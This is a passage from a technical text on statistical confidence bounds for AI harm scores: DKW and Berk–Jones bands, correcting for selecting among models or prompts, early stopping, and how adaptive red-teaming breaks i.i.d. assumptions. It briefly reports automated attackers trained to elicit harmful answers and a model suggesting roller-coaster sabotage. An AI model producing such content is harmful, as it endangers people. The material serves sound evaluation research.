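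Dümbgen and Wellner refined the Berk–Jones idea in 2023. *Inference for quantile-parametrized families via CDF confidence bands* describes their band, which measures the distance between the empirical CDF, a, and a candidate value for the true CDF, b, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

K(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The divergence K measures how strongly an observed share a is evidence against a true share b. With n = 10,000, n × K is about 3 when a is 0.5122 and b is 0.5, a gap of 0.0122, which is the DKW half-width. At the top of the distribution, where a is 1, n × K reaches 3 when b is 0.9997, a gap of 0.0003, which is the rule-of-three bound. The Dümbgen–Wellner band allows n × K to be somewhat larger than 3 because it has to cover every height at once, and it adds a correction that grows very slowly toward the ends. The evaluator finds the cutoff by simulating uniform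 random numbers. The band remains valid for scores with ties.

In the middle of the distribution, the width of this band shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as DKW's does. At the extreme ends it shrinks almost as fast as 1/n. The exact rate there is ln(ln n)/n, and ln(ln n) is only 2.2 for 10,000 conversations and 3.0 for a billion.

Bartl and Mendelson (2023), in *On a Variance Dependent Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, show that no band of this kind can avoid that factor. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−c₁Δn),

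|Fn(x) − F(x)| ≤ √( Δ × min(F(x), 1 − F(x)) )

at every x where F(x) is between Δ and 1 − Δ. The allowed error thus shrinks toward both ends, in line with the standard deviation. The result requires Δ to be at least c₀ ln(ln n)/n, and they prove that some such requirement is necessary for a bound that covers all scores together. For a single preset score it isn't. The factor is thus the price of choosing a threshold after seeing the data, and it is a low one.

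An evaluator can't compute a limit from this inequality, because Bartl and Mendelson leave the constants c₀ and c₁ unspecified.

### How the bands compare on real data

*Quantile Risk Control*, by Snell, Zollo and colleagues, compares several of these methods on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs in which a system has to recognize 80 kinds of object. The earlier example, with a CVaR limit of 0.971 and an actual value of 0.228, comes from this comparison. The system listed every kind of object for which its confidence exceeded a cutoff. The loss for each photograph was 1 minus the average of two rates: the share of the kinds present that the system listed, and the share of the kinds absent that it left out.

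In each of 1,000 trials, they split 2,000 photographs at random into 500 for computing limits and 1,500 for measuring the actual loss. For each method, they chose the cutoff with the lowest limit from 500 candidates, and divided δ = 0.05 by 500 to allow for the choice. The table gives averages over the trials. The actual losses differ between rows because the methods led to different cutoffs.

| Method | 90% quantile: limit | Actual | CVaR, worst 10%: limit | Actual |
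|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKW | 0.287 | 0.150 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov band | 0.287 | 0.150 | 0.971 | 0.228 |
| Exact limits at single positions | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.454 | 0.208 |
| Berk–Jones band | 0.179 | 0.134 | 0.453 | 0.208 |
| Truncated Berk–Jones band | not reported | not reported | 0.419 | 0.207 |

The first row makes DKW look worse than it is. For CVaR, Snell and colleagues used DKW to compute separate limits on 50 quantiles and divided δ by 50 again, although a DKW band covers all quantiles at once. This raised ε to about 0.115, which is more than the 10 percent tail, so the limit was 1 for every cutoff and the choice among them was arbitrary. The actual CVaR was exactly 0.5, which is what a system gets if it lists every kind of object or none. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov row is very close to what a proper DKW band would give.

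Even compared with that row, Berk–Jones cuts the CVaR limit by more than half. It also led to a slightly better system, because a limit that mostly reflects the ceiling is of little use for choosing between cutoffs. The exact method gave the lowest limit on a single quantile, as expected, because its guarantee only has to cover that quantile.

The best CVaR limit, 0.419, is still twice the actual value. Much of the excess comes from comparing 500 cutoffs using only 500 photographs. In the two tests with a fixed cutoff, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov band failed in 3.1 and 2.8 percent of trials, and the Berk–Jones band failed in 2.0 and 2.1 percent. The version truncated at both ends failed in 4.1 and 4.3 percent, which was closest to the intended rate of 5 percent.

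### Simulating the next batch

The method in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, September 2026) gives much lower limits than Berk–Jones, but its proof is incomplete. Its limit applies to a future batch of m conversations instead of the whole distribution. The evaluator's n existing scores divide the scale into n + 1 intervals, and each new score will fall into one of them. Before either sample is drawn, every possible allocation of the m new scores to the intervals is equally likely. The method generates many allocations at random, moves each new score to the top of its interval, and calculates the batch's CVaR for each allocation. The 1 − δ quantile of the results is the upper limit.

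The tests covered three tasks. Each test used 200 scores to set a cutoff and 500 to check it, and was repeated 1,000 times. The aim was to keep CVaR for the worst 20 percent at or below 0.4 with 90 percent confidence. A CVaR closer to 0.4, without exceeding it, means the method was less conservative.

| Task | Truncated Berk–Jones: target met | Distance from target | Occupancy method: target met | Distance from target | Normal approximation: target met |
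|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding polyps in gut images | 100% | 0.324 | 93.5% | 0.120 | 84.4% |
| Objects in photographs | 100% | 0.325 | 95.9% | 0.082 | 84.1% |
| Emotions in comments | 100% | 0.336 | 92.5% | 0.139 | 84.4% |

The last column is the normal approximation from *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*. This method came closest to its target in that paper's test with 6,000 prompts. With 200 scores, it fell short of the intended 90 percent on all three tasks, so it isn't reliable for small samples.

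The occupancy method's guarantee held in these tests, but its proof has a gap. The equal likelihood holds on average over all samples the evaluator might have drawn, but the proof wrongly assumes it also holds for the particular sample in hand. For example, if the 200 scores happen to be unusually low, more of the new scores than expected will land in the top interval.

When the batch is extremely large and the risk measure is the ordinary average, the method of Shi and colleagues gives the same limit as Gaffke's, which Vlassis and Thomas proved valid. That special case took 21 years to prove, which suggests that the general case won't be easy. Until someone proves the method valid for CVaR, it is better suited to internal monitoring than to a formal safety claim. Its limit also applies to the next batch of a stated size, not to the system's whole score distribution.

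### A floor for every distribution-free method

Tighter bands can't remove the uncertainty about events that the sample missed. The argument that gave a minimum limit of 11.3 percent for 25 agent scenarios applies here too. If a system scores 1 with probability 0.0002995 and 0 otherwise, 5 percent of samples of 10,000 conversations will contain only zeros. So no analysis of 10,000 conversations can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a probability of about 0.0003 that a conversation scores 1.

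The same argument gives a lowest possible limit on CVaR, which is 0.0003/α for a sample of zeros.

| Tail fraction | Lowest possible CVaR limit | DKW limit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | 0.006 | 0.245 |
| Worst 1% | 0.03 | 1 |
| Worst 0.1% | 0.30 | 1 |
| Worst 0.03% | almost 1 | 1 |

The Gaffke limit with c = 0 reaches this floor exactly, so a better statistical method cannot improve the limit for a sample with no failures. The evaluator can improve it only by collecting more conversations or adding assumptions about the tail.

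A widely used system can fail often even when its failure rate is low. At a failure rate of 0.0003, a service that handles 1.2 billion messages a week would have 360,000 failures a week. Showing that a failure happens less than once in 10 million conversations takes about 30 million independent conversations without one, and a grader reliable enough to notice the failure if it occurred.

### When DKW is still the sensible choice

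For a harm score with a handful of levels, exact limits at preset thresholds are better than DKW throughout the tail and take only a few lines of code. DKW is more useful for questions about a large part of the distribution. For the worst 25 percent of 10,000 conversations, it adds at most 0.049 to CVaR. Near the median, it is also narrower than a Berk–Jones band, which uses part of its error allowance on the tails.

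DKW also suits systems that are easy to run many times. Budde and colleagues use it for simulations of formal models, where a hundred times as many runs may take only some extra computer time. The half-width depends only on n and δ, so anyone can check it with a pocket calculator, whereas a regulator needs software to verify the critical value of a Berk–Jones band. For ordinary averages, *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* points out that DKW can be noticeably tighter than Hoeffding's inequality because it uses the observed scores. With harm scores, this happens only if even the least harmful conversations score well above 0, which is rare.

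The strongest reason to use DKW is that evaluators can use the band to answer questions they didn't think of before the test. They can keep this advantage and still get good limits in the tail if they decide beforehand to allot an error probability of 0.04 to exact limits for the thresholds they care about most and 0.01 to a DKW band for everything else. All the limits then hold simultaneously with 95 percent confidence. With 10,000 conversations, the half-width of the band rises from 0.0122 to 0.0152. If there is a single main threshold and no conversation exceeds it, the exact limit there rises from 0.030 to 0.032 percent.

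## Comparing several models and checking results before the end

Nearly every limit so far applies to one model, tested once, with a sample size set in advance. Evaluators often test several models or prompts and report the best one, or watch the results come in and stop when they look good enough. Both practices raise the error probability, even if the scores are still i.i.d.

### Reporting the best of 20

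Suppose 20 models all fail in 0.03 percent of conversations, and an evaluator tests each on its own 10,000 conversations. Each model has about a 5 percent chance of showing no failures in its test. If it shows none, its exact upper limit is 0.02995 percent, just below its true rate. For one model, the limit is therefore wrong 5 percent of the time, as intended. But an evaluator who reports the model with the fewest failures will report a wrong limit whenever at least one of the 20 shows no failures, which happens 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰).

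DKW bands have the same weakness. With continuous scores and independent samples, the chance that at least one of 20 bands fails is also about 64 percent. If the evaluator tests all the models on the same prompts, the errors in the bands are correlated and the chance is lower by an unknown amount.

The standard correction, which Snell and colleagues used for their 500 cutoffs, is to divide δ by the number of candidates, K. The chance that any band fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, K × δ/K, or δ. This is true however the evaluator picks the winner and however the models' results depend on each other. The one-sided half-width becomes

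√( ln(K/δ) / (2n) )

| Candidates | Half-width, n = 10,000 | Conversations per model for a half-width of 0.0122 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0122 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 0.0173 | 20,000 |
| 100 | 0.0195 | 25,400 |
| 1,000 | 0.0223 | 33,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0290 | 56,100 |

Correcting for K models widens the band only slightly because K appears only inside a logarithm. Exact limits in the tail widen somewhat more in proportion. With 20 candidates, the upper limit for a model with no failures doubles from 0.03 to 0.06 percent.

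K must count every candidate that could have ended up in the report. A developer who tries 200 prompts and mentions 20 must divide the allowed error probability by 200.

The evaluator can avoid the correction by picking a winner from the existing results and then testing only that model on new conversations. For 20 models, this takes 10,000 extra conversations, while getting the same half-width by dividing δ would take 200,000. If new conversations aren't available, the evaluator can choose the winner using half of each model's 10,000 and draw the band from the other half. The half-width is then 0.0173, the same as dividing δ by 20, so splitting gives a narrower band with more than 20 candidates and a wider one with fewer. Either way, the evaluator has to report the second result even if it is disappointing, because moving on to the runner-up would add another candidate.

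Corrected bands also allow comparisons between models. With two-sided bands for 20 models, the half-width is 0.0183, and all 190 pairwise comparisons are valid simultaneously. The evaluator can conclude that one model exceeds a threshold less often than another only if the shares of their sampled conversations above it differ by more than 3.7 percentage points. The bands therefore can't distinguish two models that each exceed the threshold in 3 percent of sampled conversations or fewer.

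*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) ranks models by comparing the average of each model's worst outcomes at every tail fraction, and adjusts the confidence level for the number of pairs compared. Flan-T5, an older open model, ranked near last by the tail-based methods but sixth by how often it beat other models. The paper's tests rely on large-sample approximations and assume that scores have a smooth density, so the theory doesn't cover harm scores that are mostly 0.

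### Choosing a system prompt

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) applies the correction to system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. The developer sets a threshold for a risk measure, such as a quantile or CVaR, and computes an upper limit on that measure for each candidate prompt. The method returns every prompt whose limit is below the threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of every returned prompt is also below the threshold. The developer can therefore use the same data to pick the most helpful of these prompts, without a further correction.

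Each pair of a prompt and a loss function counts once toward K, so grading 20 prompts for both toxicity and bias would mean dividing δ by 40. Computing several risk measures from the same toxicity scores doesn't add to K.

In the chatbot experiment, Flan-T5-XXL answered questions from a public Anthropic dataset under 20 system prompts, with 3,500 questions used to compute the confidence limits. One model scored toxicity and another scored helpfulness. The aim was to keep the 92.5 percent quantile of toxicity at or below 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. Under the most helpful prompt overall, this quantile exceeded 0.05 on held-out questions, and the model's answer at that quantile suggested how to sabotage a roller coaster. Under the most helpful prompt among those that passed, the quantile stayed within 0.05, and the model refused the same request.

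Zollo and colleagues used a Berk–Jones band. A DKW band corrected for 20 prompts would have had a half-width of 0.029, so the limit would have been the sample's 95.4 percent quantile, which is still informative. The experiment shows why average helpfulness is a poor basis for choosing a prompt, but a single comparison can't show how often the guarantee holds. The method can return no prompts, in which case the developer has to improve the system or accept a higher threshold.

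### Reporting many models from the same data

Dividing δ by K keeps the probability that any of the K bands is wrong to at most δ. *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) uses a weaker criterion, the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of reported bands that miss their true CDF. If an evaluator reports 20 bands, a false coverage rate of 5 percent means one wrong band per report on average. That may be acceptable for someone surveying many configurations, but less so for a regulator who relies on all 20.

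Their method lets the evaluator choose which R of the K candidates to report by any rule, using the same data as for the bands:

1. For each candidate and each possible CDF, find the largest gap from the empirical CDF. The DKW inequality turns this gap into a p-value, p, an upper limit on the chance of so large a gap if that CDF were the true one.
2. Convert p into an e-value, (1 − τ)p^(−τ), where τ is a number between 0 and 1 fixed in advance. An e-value is never negative and averages at most 1 for the true CDF, so a large one is evidence against the CDF in question.
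3. Choose the R candidates to report.
4. For each of them, draw a band around all the CDFs with an e-value below K/(δR).

The result is an ordinary DKW band with δ replaced by [(1 − τ)δR/K]^(1/τ), and it keeps the false coverage rate at or below δ under any selection rule. A reported band's error is 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise. The band fails only if the true CDF's e-value is at least K/(δR), so its error is at most δR/K times that e-value. Averaging the errors over the R reported bands cancels R, so the average is at most δ/K times the sum of all K e-values. That sum has an expected value of at most K, so the false coverage rate, which is the expected average error, is at most δ.

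The method helps when an evaluator reports a large share of a very large pool. In a simulation with 2,000 prediction models, 1,000 of them reported, 100 samples and δ = 0.1, the two-sided half-width was 0.179. Dividing δ by 2,000 would have given 0.230. (The published comparison has 0.223, which corresponds to dividing by 1,000.)

The measured gain over sample splitting is less convincing. With 31 candidates and 200 samples, the new method's bands were 16 to 17 percent narrower, and its guaranteed error at the 75 percent quantile was 1 to 3 percent lower. But Farzaneh and Simeone gave the splitting method only 70 percent of the samples it needed to match the new method's width, and that alone makes the new bands about 16 percent narrower. Splitting the samples evenly would have given a half-width of 0.122, narrower than the new method's in every test with up to 20 reported candidates. In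 one experiment, on telecom network data, splitting sometimes gave the better guarantee when data were plentiful.

They also report that uncorrected bands failed 37.2 percent of the time on BIRD, a benchmark of database questions, against a target of 10 percent. Selection may not be the main reason. The true distribution is unknown for a real benchmark, so in a similar test they checked bands from 100 questions against 100 held-out questions, which also have sampling error. With continuous scores, that check would make an uncorrected band appear to fail about 37 percent of the time even without selection. In the simulation with 2,000 models, where they knew the true distribution, uncorrected bands failed between 7.8 and 10.6 percent of the time, close to the target. Keeping half of the candidates is mild selection, though, and picking a single winner can raise the failure rate much more.

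If the evaluator reports only a single winner, the new method's band is never narrower than the band from dividing δ by K. With 20 candidates, 10,000 conversations and the best choice of τ, a one-sided version of the new method has a half-width of 0.0215, compared with 0.0173 from dividing δ by K. The new method becomes narrower only if the evaluator reports at least 17 of the 20 candidates.

### Stopping when the results look good

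Suppose an evaluator tests one model, redraws the 95 percent band after every conversation and stops as soon as the upper limit is low enough. At any one sample size, the band fails at most 5 percent of the time. But it can fail at different sizes in different tests, so the chance that it fails at some point during a test can exceed 5 percent. This evaluator also tends to stop when the sample makes the model look safer than it is.

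If the test could go on forever, the band would be certain to fail at some point. By the law of the iterated logarithm, which Smirnov proved for the empirical CDF in 1944, the largest gap for a continuous F keeps returning to about

√( ln(ln n) / (2n) )

The DKW half-width is √(ln(20)/(2n)). Since ln(ln n) grows without limit, it eventually exceeds ln(20), and from then on the gap will exceed the half-width again and again. *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing* (Howard and Ramdas, 2019) proves the corresponding result for limits on a single quantile.

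The two formulas cross only at about 485 million conversations, but the risk of failure builds up much earlier. If an evaluator checks the band after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 conversations, nine tenths of the data at each check after the first are new, so each check carries a nearly independent 5 percent chance of failure. Four fully independent checks would include at least one failure 18.5 percent of the time.

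Looking at the data early does not weaken the guarantee if the evaluator always completes the planned 10,000 conversations and reports the final band. An evaluator who may want to stop early can plan a few looks and divide δ among them. With ten looks and an equal split, each look gets an error probability of 0.005, and the half-width at 10,000 conversations rises from 0.0122 to 0.0163. If the first nine looks get only 0.001 each, the last gets 0.041 and has a half-width of 0.0126. The early bands are then wider than under an equal split, so this suits an evaluator who would stop early only for a very clear result.

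The two corrections multiply. For 20 models checked ten times each, the evaluator divides δ by 200, which gives a half-width of 0.0204 at 10,000 conversations.

### Bands that hold at every sample size

Howard and Ramdas also give a band that holds at all sample sizes together, so the evaluator can stop at any time and for any reason. In its one-sided form, the half-width for every n from a chosen starting size m onward is

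0.85 × √( [ ln(1 + ln(n/m)) + 0.8 ln(806/δ) ] / n )

The formula is valid for δ up to about 0.12. The table uses m = 1 and δ = 0.05.

| Conversations n | One look | Last of ten equal looks | Any number of looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0387 | 0.0515 | 0.0842 |
| 10,000 | 0.0122 | 0.0163 | 0.0270 |
| 100,000 | 0.0039 | 0.0051 | 0.0086 |

The band is a little over twice as wide as the ordinary one, so matching the ordinary width takes about five times as many conversations. The ratio grows extremely slowly with n.

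The proof divides the test into stretches, each ending at a sample size about 1 percent larger than the last. An older inequality limits the chance of a large gap anywhere in a stretch to twice the chance of a slightly smaller gap at its end. The DKW inequality then limits the chance of that smaller gap. Each later stretch gets a smaller share of δ, so the total chance of error stays within δ. The number of stretches grows with ln n, and the DKW formula takes a logarithm of the error probability, so the half-width contains a logarithm of a logarithm.

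If a test has a fixed maximum size, dividing δ by the number of planned checks is often better than using the Howard and Ramdas band. An evaluator who will stop by 10,000 conversations can check the results after each one by using δ/10,000 every time. This gives a final half-width of 0.0247, compared with 0.0270 for the Howard and Ramdas band. Their band is narrower at the end only for maximum sizes above roughly 150,000, and is more useful for monitoring with no planned end.

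Their other limits are much tighter in the tail. One applies to a single quantile chosen in advance. For the 99 percent quantile after 10,000 conversations, its margin is 0.0048, so the upper limit is the sample's 99.48 percent quantile. In the running example that is 0.5, the same as the exact limit for a single look. They also give a band that covers all quantiles at every sample size and narrows toward the tail. Its simplified formula has a margin of 0.0086 at the 99 percent quantile, which gives a limit of 0.9, whereas the constant-width band gives only the ceiling of 1.

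Because these limits all hold simultaneously, the evaluator may keep the lowest one seen so far, even if later data raise the current limit. Howard and Ramdas warn that keeping the lowest limit can mislead if the scores aren't i.i.d. With two-sided limits, a lower limit from one time may end up above an upper limit from another, which is a useful sign that the scores may not be i.i.d., for example because the developer changed the model during the test.

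### Sequential tests of language models

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses limits of this kind to reduce the number of benchmark questions needed. The method estimates a new model's average accuracy on a fixed list of questions, using earlier models' answers to predict which questions will be most informative. For each possible value of the average, the method runs a betting game that is fair or unfavorable if that value is correct, and rules the value out once the winnings reach 1/δ times the starting stake. As in Reeve's proof of the DKW inequality, the chance that the winnings ever get that high for the correct value is at most δ, so the evaluator can stop at any time.

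On some datasets, picking questions uniformly at random worked better than the adaptive rules. The method bounds average accuracy, so it gives no information about the shape of the tail. But uniform random sampling would also suit an evaluator who wants a confidence band for the score distribution.

An evaluator choosing among several models can test the close contenders more and stop early. Howard and Ramdas propose an algorithm for finding the candidate with the best value at a chosen quantile. It divides δ among the candidates, keeps sampling the current leader and its strongest rival, and stops when their confidence limits no longer overlap. Earlier results determine which candidate it samples next, but each candidate's own scores remain i.i.d. In simulations with ten candidates, the best version of the algorithm needed at most a fifth as many samples as two earlier algorithms.

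Those simulations allowed an error of 0.025 in the quantile level, which is too coarse for the worst 1 percent. The number of samples needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the allowed error, so comparing rare failures would still take many samples. For two models, directly testing the difference between their quantiles usually needed about 25 percent fewer samples than waiting for their separate intervals to stop overlapping, but this advantage shrank or disappeared for extreme quantiles.

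## When red-teamers choose each test from earlier results

Red-teamers, the people or programs that search a system for failures, use each test's score to decide what to try next. Their scores therefore usually don't all come from the same distribution, whereas an evaluator who only checks the results early can still draw every score from one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this freedom to choose tests as a key advantage over fixed benchmarks, because a red team can fit its tests to the system in front of it. In *CART* (2026), an automated system that used each test's result to help choose the next test found more failures and a higher average risk than replaying fixed tests did, for every model with a baseline. Going back to fixed tests would simplify the statistics but make the search for failures worse.

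### How adaptive testing breaks the i.i.d. assumption

Suppose a model fails in 1 percent of conversations on one topic and 20 percent on another. A red team starts with the first topic, alternates between the two until it sees a failure, and then stays with the topic that produced it. The scores are not independent, because the first failure determines the topic of every later test. They also aren't identically distributed, since the first conversation is always on the safer topic and the 500th is usually on the riskier one. In about 1 campaign in 20, the first failure comes from the safer topic, and the team measures a failure rate near 1 percent. In the other campaigns, the rate is near 20 percent. With 10,000 conversations, a DKW band around either result would have a half-width of 0.0122, but a second campaign by the same team could give a rate about 19 percentage points away.

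Automated attackers show both effects. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained one language model to draw harmful answers from a second, while the second learned to resist. The attacker's median success rate rose from about 4 percent at the start of training to about 40 percent at the end, so its attacks did not all have the same chance of success. Its attacks on any one subject also became 37 to 39 percent less varied than the untrained attacker's.

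Tava ran the whole process three times with different random seeds. Each run produced 36,864 attacks, and the runs' average success rates were 33.5, 17.3 and 25.2 percent. If the attacks had been i.i.d., a two-sided 95 percent margin for each average would have been about 0.7 percentage points. The averages differed by 8 to 16 points, so the number of attacks in one run is a poor guide to how well its result predicts the next run.

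### What still holds at a threshold fixed in advance

Write Fᵢ(x) for the probability that the i-th score is at most x, given everything that happened before that test. The red team can choose the i-th test from the earlier results in any way it likes. The average of these functions over all n tests is the time-averaged distribution:

F̄n(x) = (1/n) × [F₁(x) + F₂(x) + … + Fₙ(x)]

For i.i.d. scores, every Fᵢ equals F, so F̄n is simply F.

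Now fix one threshold x before the first test and keep a running total. After each test, add 1 if the score was at most x, and subtract Fᵢ(x) either way. Given the past, the expected change is zero, however the red team chose the test. A total with this property is a martingale. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far it can drift:

P( Fn(x) − F̄n(x) > ε ) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

This is the same bound as for independent scores. The proof in that case limits the average of exp(λ × change) for each test to exp(λ²/8) and multiplies the n limits together. The limit for a single test requires only that the change has an expected value of zero and a range of length 1. Both conditions hold given any earlier results, so the limits can still be multiplied. Setting λ = 4ε then gives the bound.

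With 10,000 tests and δ = 0.05, the half-width at one threshold is therefore still 0.0122. An evaluator with several preset thresholds can divide δ among them. With ten thresholds, the half-width is 0.0163 for upper limits on harm alone and 0.0173 for limits in both directions. The five-level rubric in the running example has four thresholds, so its half-width for upper limits alone is 0.0148.

Like the DKW band, these margins are weak in the tail, but tighter limits also survive adaptive testing. Mineiro and Howard (2023), in *Time-Uniform Confidence Bands for the CDF under Nonstationarity*, use a fair bet of the same general kind as the one in Reeve's proof. For an upper limit on a failure rate, the bet works like this:

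1. Before the test, choose a positive number λ and start with a fortune of 1.
2. If the next test has a failure probability p, given the past, divide the fortune by 1 − p(1 − e^(−λ)). If the test fails, also multiply the fortune by e^(−λ). The expected fortune stays the same whatever p is.
3. The fortune reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The evaluator doesn't know the separate values of p, but for a given average p̄ the fortune is smallest when they are all equal.

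After n tests with k failures, this gives

p̄ ≤ [1 − exp(−(λk + ln(1/δ))/n)] / (1 − e^(−λ))

Suppose an adaptive campaign had produced the 10,000 scores in the running example. The table uses λ = 0.5 throughout, and each limit has 95 percent confidence on its own.

| Share of tests above | In the sample | Azuma–Hoeffding | Betting limit, λ = 0.5 | Exact limit for independent scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
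| 0 | 3% | 4.22% | 3.86% | 3.30% |
| 0.2 | 1% | 2.22% | 1.34% | 1.18% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 1.42% | 0.33% | 0.29% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 1.22% | 0.08% | 0.03% |

When there are no failures and λ is very large, the formula gives the rule of three, so that rule also holds for adaptive testing. Dividing δ among the four thresholds gives a joint band, from which the evaluator can compute CVaR. The limit for the worst 5 percent is 0.27, compared with 0.24 for independent scores, and the limit for the worst 1 percent is 0.66 rather than 0.63. Adaptive testing therefore loses little precision when the rubric is short.

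The larger problem is that the limit applies to F̄n, an average over the tests that this red team ran, including the early ones from before it had learned anything. Suppose attacks succeed 0.1 percent of the time in the first 9,000 tests and 40 percent of the time in the last 1,000. The average is 4.1 percent, and a valid upper limit would be about 5.3 percent, but the next attack has a 40 percent chance of success.

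### A sequence that defeats the DKW band

Adaptive testing can completely destroy the DKW band's guarantee of covering all thresholds at once.

Suppose each test has two equally likely scores, l and r, which lie one third and two thirds of the way up a gap. The first gap is the whole scale from 0 to 1. If the score is l, the next gap runs from l to r. If the score is r, the next gap runs from r to the top of the old one.

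| Test | Gap | l | r | Score | Probability of a score above 0.617 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.333 to 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.556 to 0.667 | 0.593 | 0.630 | 0.593 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 0.593 to 0.630 | 0.605 | 0.617 | 0.617 | 0 |

After four tests, no score is above 0.617, yet the average probability of such a score was 1/4.

If the tests continue, the gaps shrink toward a single limit point. Every score is below it, so the empirical CDF there is 1. But in about half the tests the score was l, and the other possible score, r, was above the limit point, so the score had a probability of 1/2 of exceeding it. In the other tests the score was r, and both possible scores were below the limit point. The time-averaged CDF at the limit point therefore tends to 3/4.

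After a million tests, an evaluator using the two-sided DKW formula would report that the two CDFs differ by less than 0.0014 everywhere. But at the limit point they differ by about 0.25, in the direction that makes the system look safer than it was. Running more tests doesn't reduce the error. The martingale bound still holds because it applies only to thresholds fixed in advance, and nobody can know the limit point before the coin tosses that determine it.

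Rakhlin and Sridharan, in *On Martingale Extensions of Vapnik–Chervonenkis Theory with Applications to Online Learning*, give a very similar example. (They put the expected error at 1/2, but their construction gives 1/4, because only half of the tests contribute and each contributes 1/2.)

### Why thresholds cause the problem

For independent data, the usual measure of complexity for a family of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a score is above a threshold, is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. Any family with a finite VC dimension has some version of the DKW guarantee, and thresholds have a VC dimension of only 1. Under arbitrary dependence, the relevant measure is the Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force a learner to make in a guessing game. In each round, the opponent names a score, the learner guesses whether it is above a hidden threshold,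 and the opponent announces the answer. The opponent can make up the answers during the game, as long as some threshold fits all of them.

The Littlestone dimension, the number of wrong guesses an opponent can force a learner to make, is infinite for thresholds on a continuous scale. The opponent names the midpoint of the range where the threshold could still be and declares the learner's guess wrong. This leaves half the range, so the opponent can do the same again forever. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) gives a short proof by this kind of repeated halving. Rakhlin and Sridharan explain that the empirical averages of a family of yes-or-no questions are certain to converge together, under every form of dependence, only if the family's Littlestone dimension is finite. Thresholds fail this condition, so no adjustment to Massart's constant could make the DKW inequality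 hold for adaptive tests.

With ten preset thresholds, however, the opponent can force at most three mistakes, because a learner who guesses with the majority of the remaining thresholds eliminates at least half of them with each mistake. Rakhlin and Sridharan attribute the difficulty partly to the infinite precision of the opponent's choices. In the example above, each gap is a third as wide as the last, so a million tests would require scores with about 477,000 decimal places, which is more precise than any grader.

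An evaluator can use this by deciding before testing to round every score up to the next thousandth. Only 1,000 thresholds then matter, and dividing δ among them gives a half-width of 0.0223 for 10,000 tests, less than twice the DKW half-width of 0.0122. Rounding raises CVaR by at most 0.001. If an evaluator wrongly uses the DKW half-width with the five-level rubric, the band fails at each of the four thresholds with probability at most 0.05, so the overall error probability is at most 0.20 instead of 0.05.

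CVaR is also less fragile than a CDF at a single point. In the example, the scores the sample missed are only slightly above the limit point, so they barely change the average of the worst cases. Rakhlin and Sridharan note that the problem disappears if a gradual ramp replaces the sharp jump at each threshold. The excess of a score over a fixed level c, used earlier to bound CVaR from above, is such a ramp.

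A related problem can arise when experts grade only a random sample of a red team's conversations and the red team learns during the campaign which ones were selected. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (2019) describes an opponent who submits numbers one at a time and learns immediately whether a random sampler kept each one. The opponent goes higher after a kept number and lower after a rejected one, halving the remaining range each time. Every number in the sample ends up below every number outside it. Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues proved in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021) that a sample of limited size can stay representative against such opponents exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite. An evaluator can avoid the problem by selecting the conversations after the campaign ends, when the red team can no longer react.

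### Bands for the time-averaged distribution

For scores with many possible values and no natural grid, Mineiro and Howard offer a band that is, in their words, "always valid and sometimes trivial". It simultaneously uses grids with 2 points, 4 points, 8 points and so on. Each point on the grid with 2^d points gets an error probability of δ/4^d, so the total is at most δ.

To find the lower edge at a score x, the evaluator takes the nearest grid point at or below x and computes a lower limit on F̄n there. The limit is also valid at x, because a CDF never decreases. A finer grid has a point closer to x, but that point has a smaller error probability and so a wider margin. The evaluator uses the highest limit from any grid and stops refining the grid when no observed score lies between x and the grid point.

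This band covers all thresholds and all sample sizes together, under any dependence. Its width depends on how concentrated the scores are. If they all fall in a tiny part of the scale, only a very fine grid can separate them. In simulations with i.i.d. scores confined to a small interval, a DKW band corrected for repeated looks was narrower than this one. Many harm scores are usually exactly 0, but the evaluator knows this in advance and can add 0 as an extra grid point.

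Mineiro and Howard also simulated a process in which each score tends to fall on the same side of the scale as most earlier scores. Two runs under the same rules drifted to different distributions, much like the red team with two topics, and the bands covered the time-averaged CDF in both. The bands describe the scores within each run but can't be used to predict the scores in a third.

Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions*, replace the fixed grids with one that the scores themselves create. Each new score splits the gap between earlier scores in which it lands. For a threshold x, let N be the number of scores that landed in the gap around x when they arrived, and let R be the number of those that were at or below x. The lower edge of the band is

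Fn(x) − R/n − λ/8 − [N ln 2 + ln(2/δ)] / (λn)

where λ is again a positive number chosen beforehand. Suppose the first three scores are 3, 1 and 5, and x is 4. The score of 3 splits the whole line, leaving x in the gap above 3. The score of 1 lands outside that gap and costs nothing. The score of 5 lands inside it. So N is 2, and R is 1 because only the 3 was below x.

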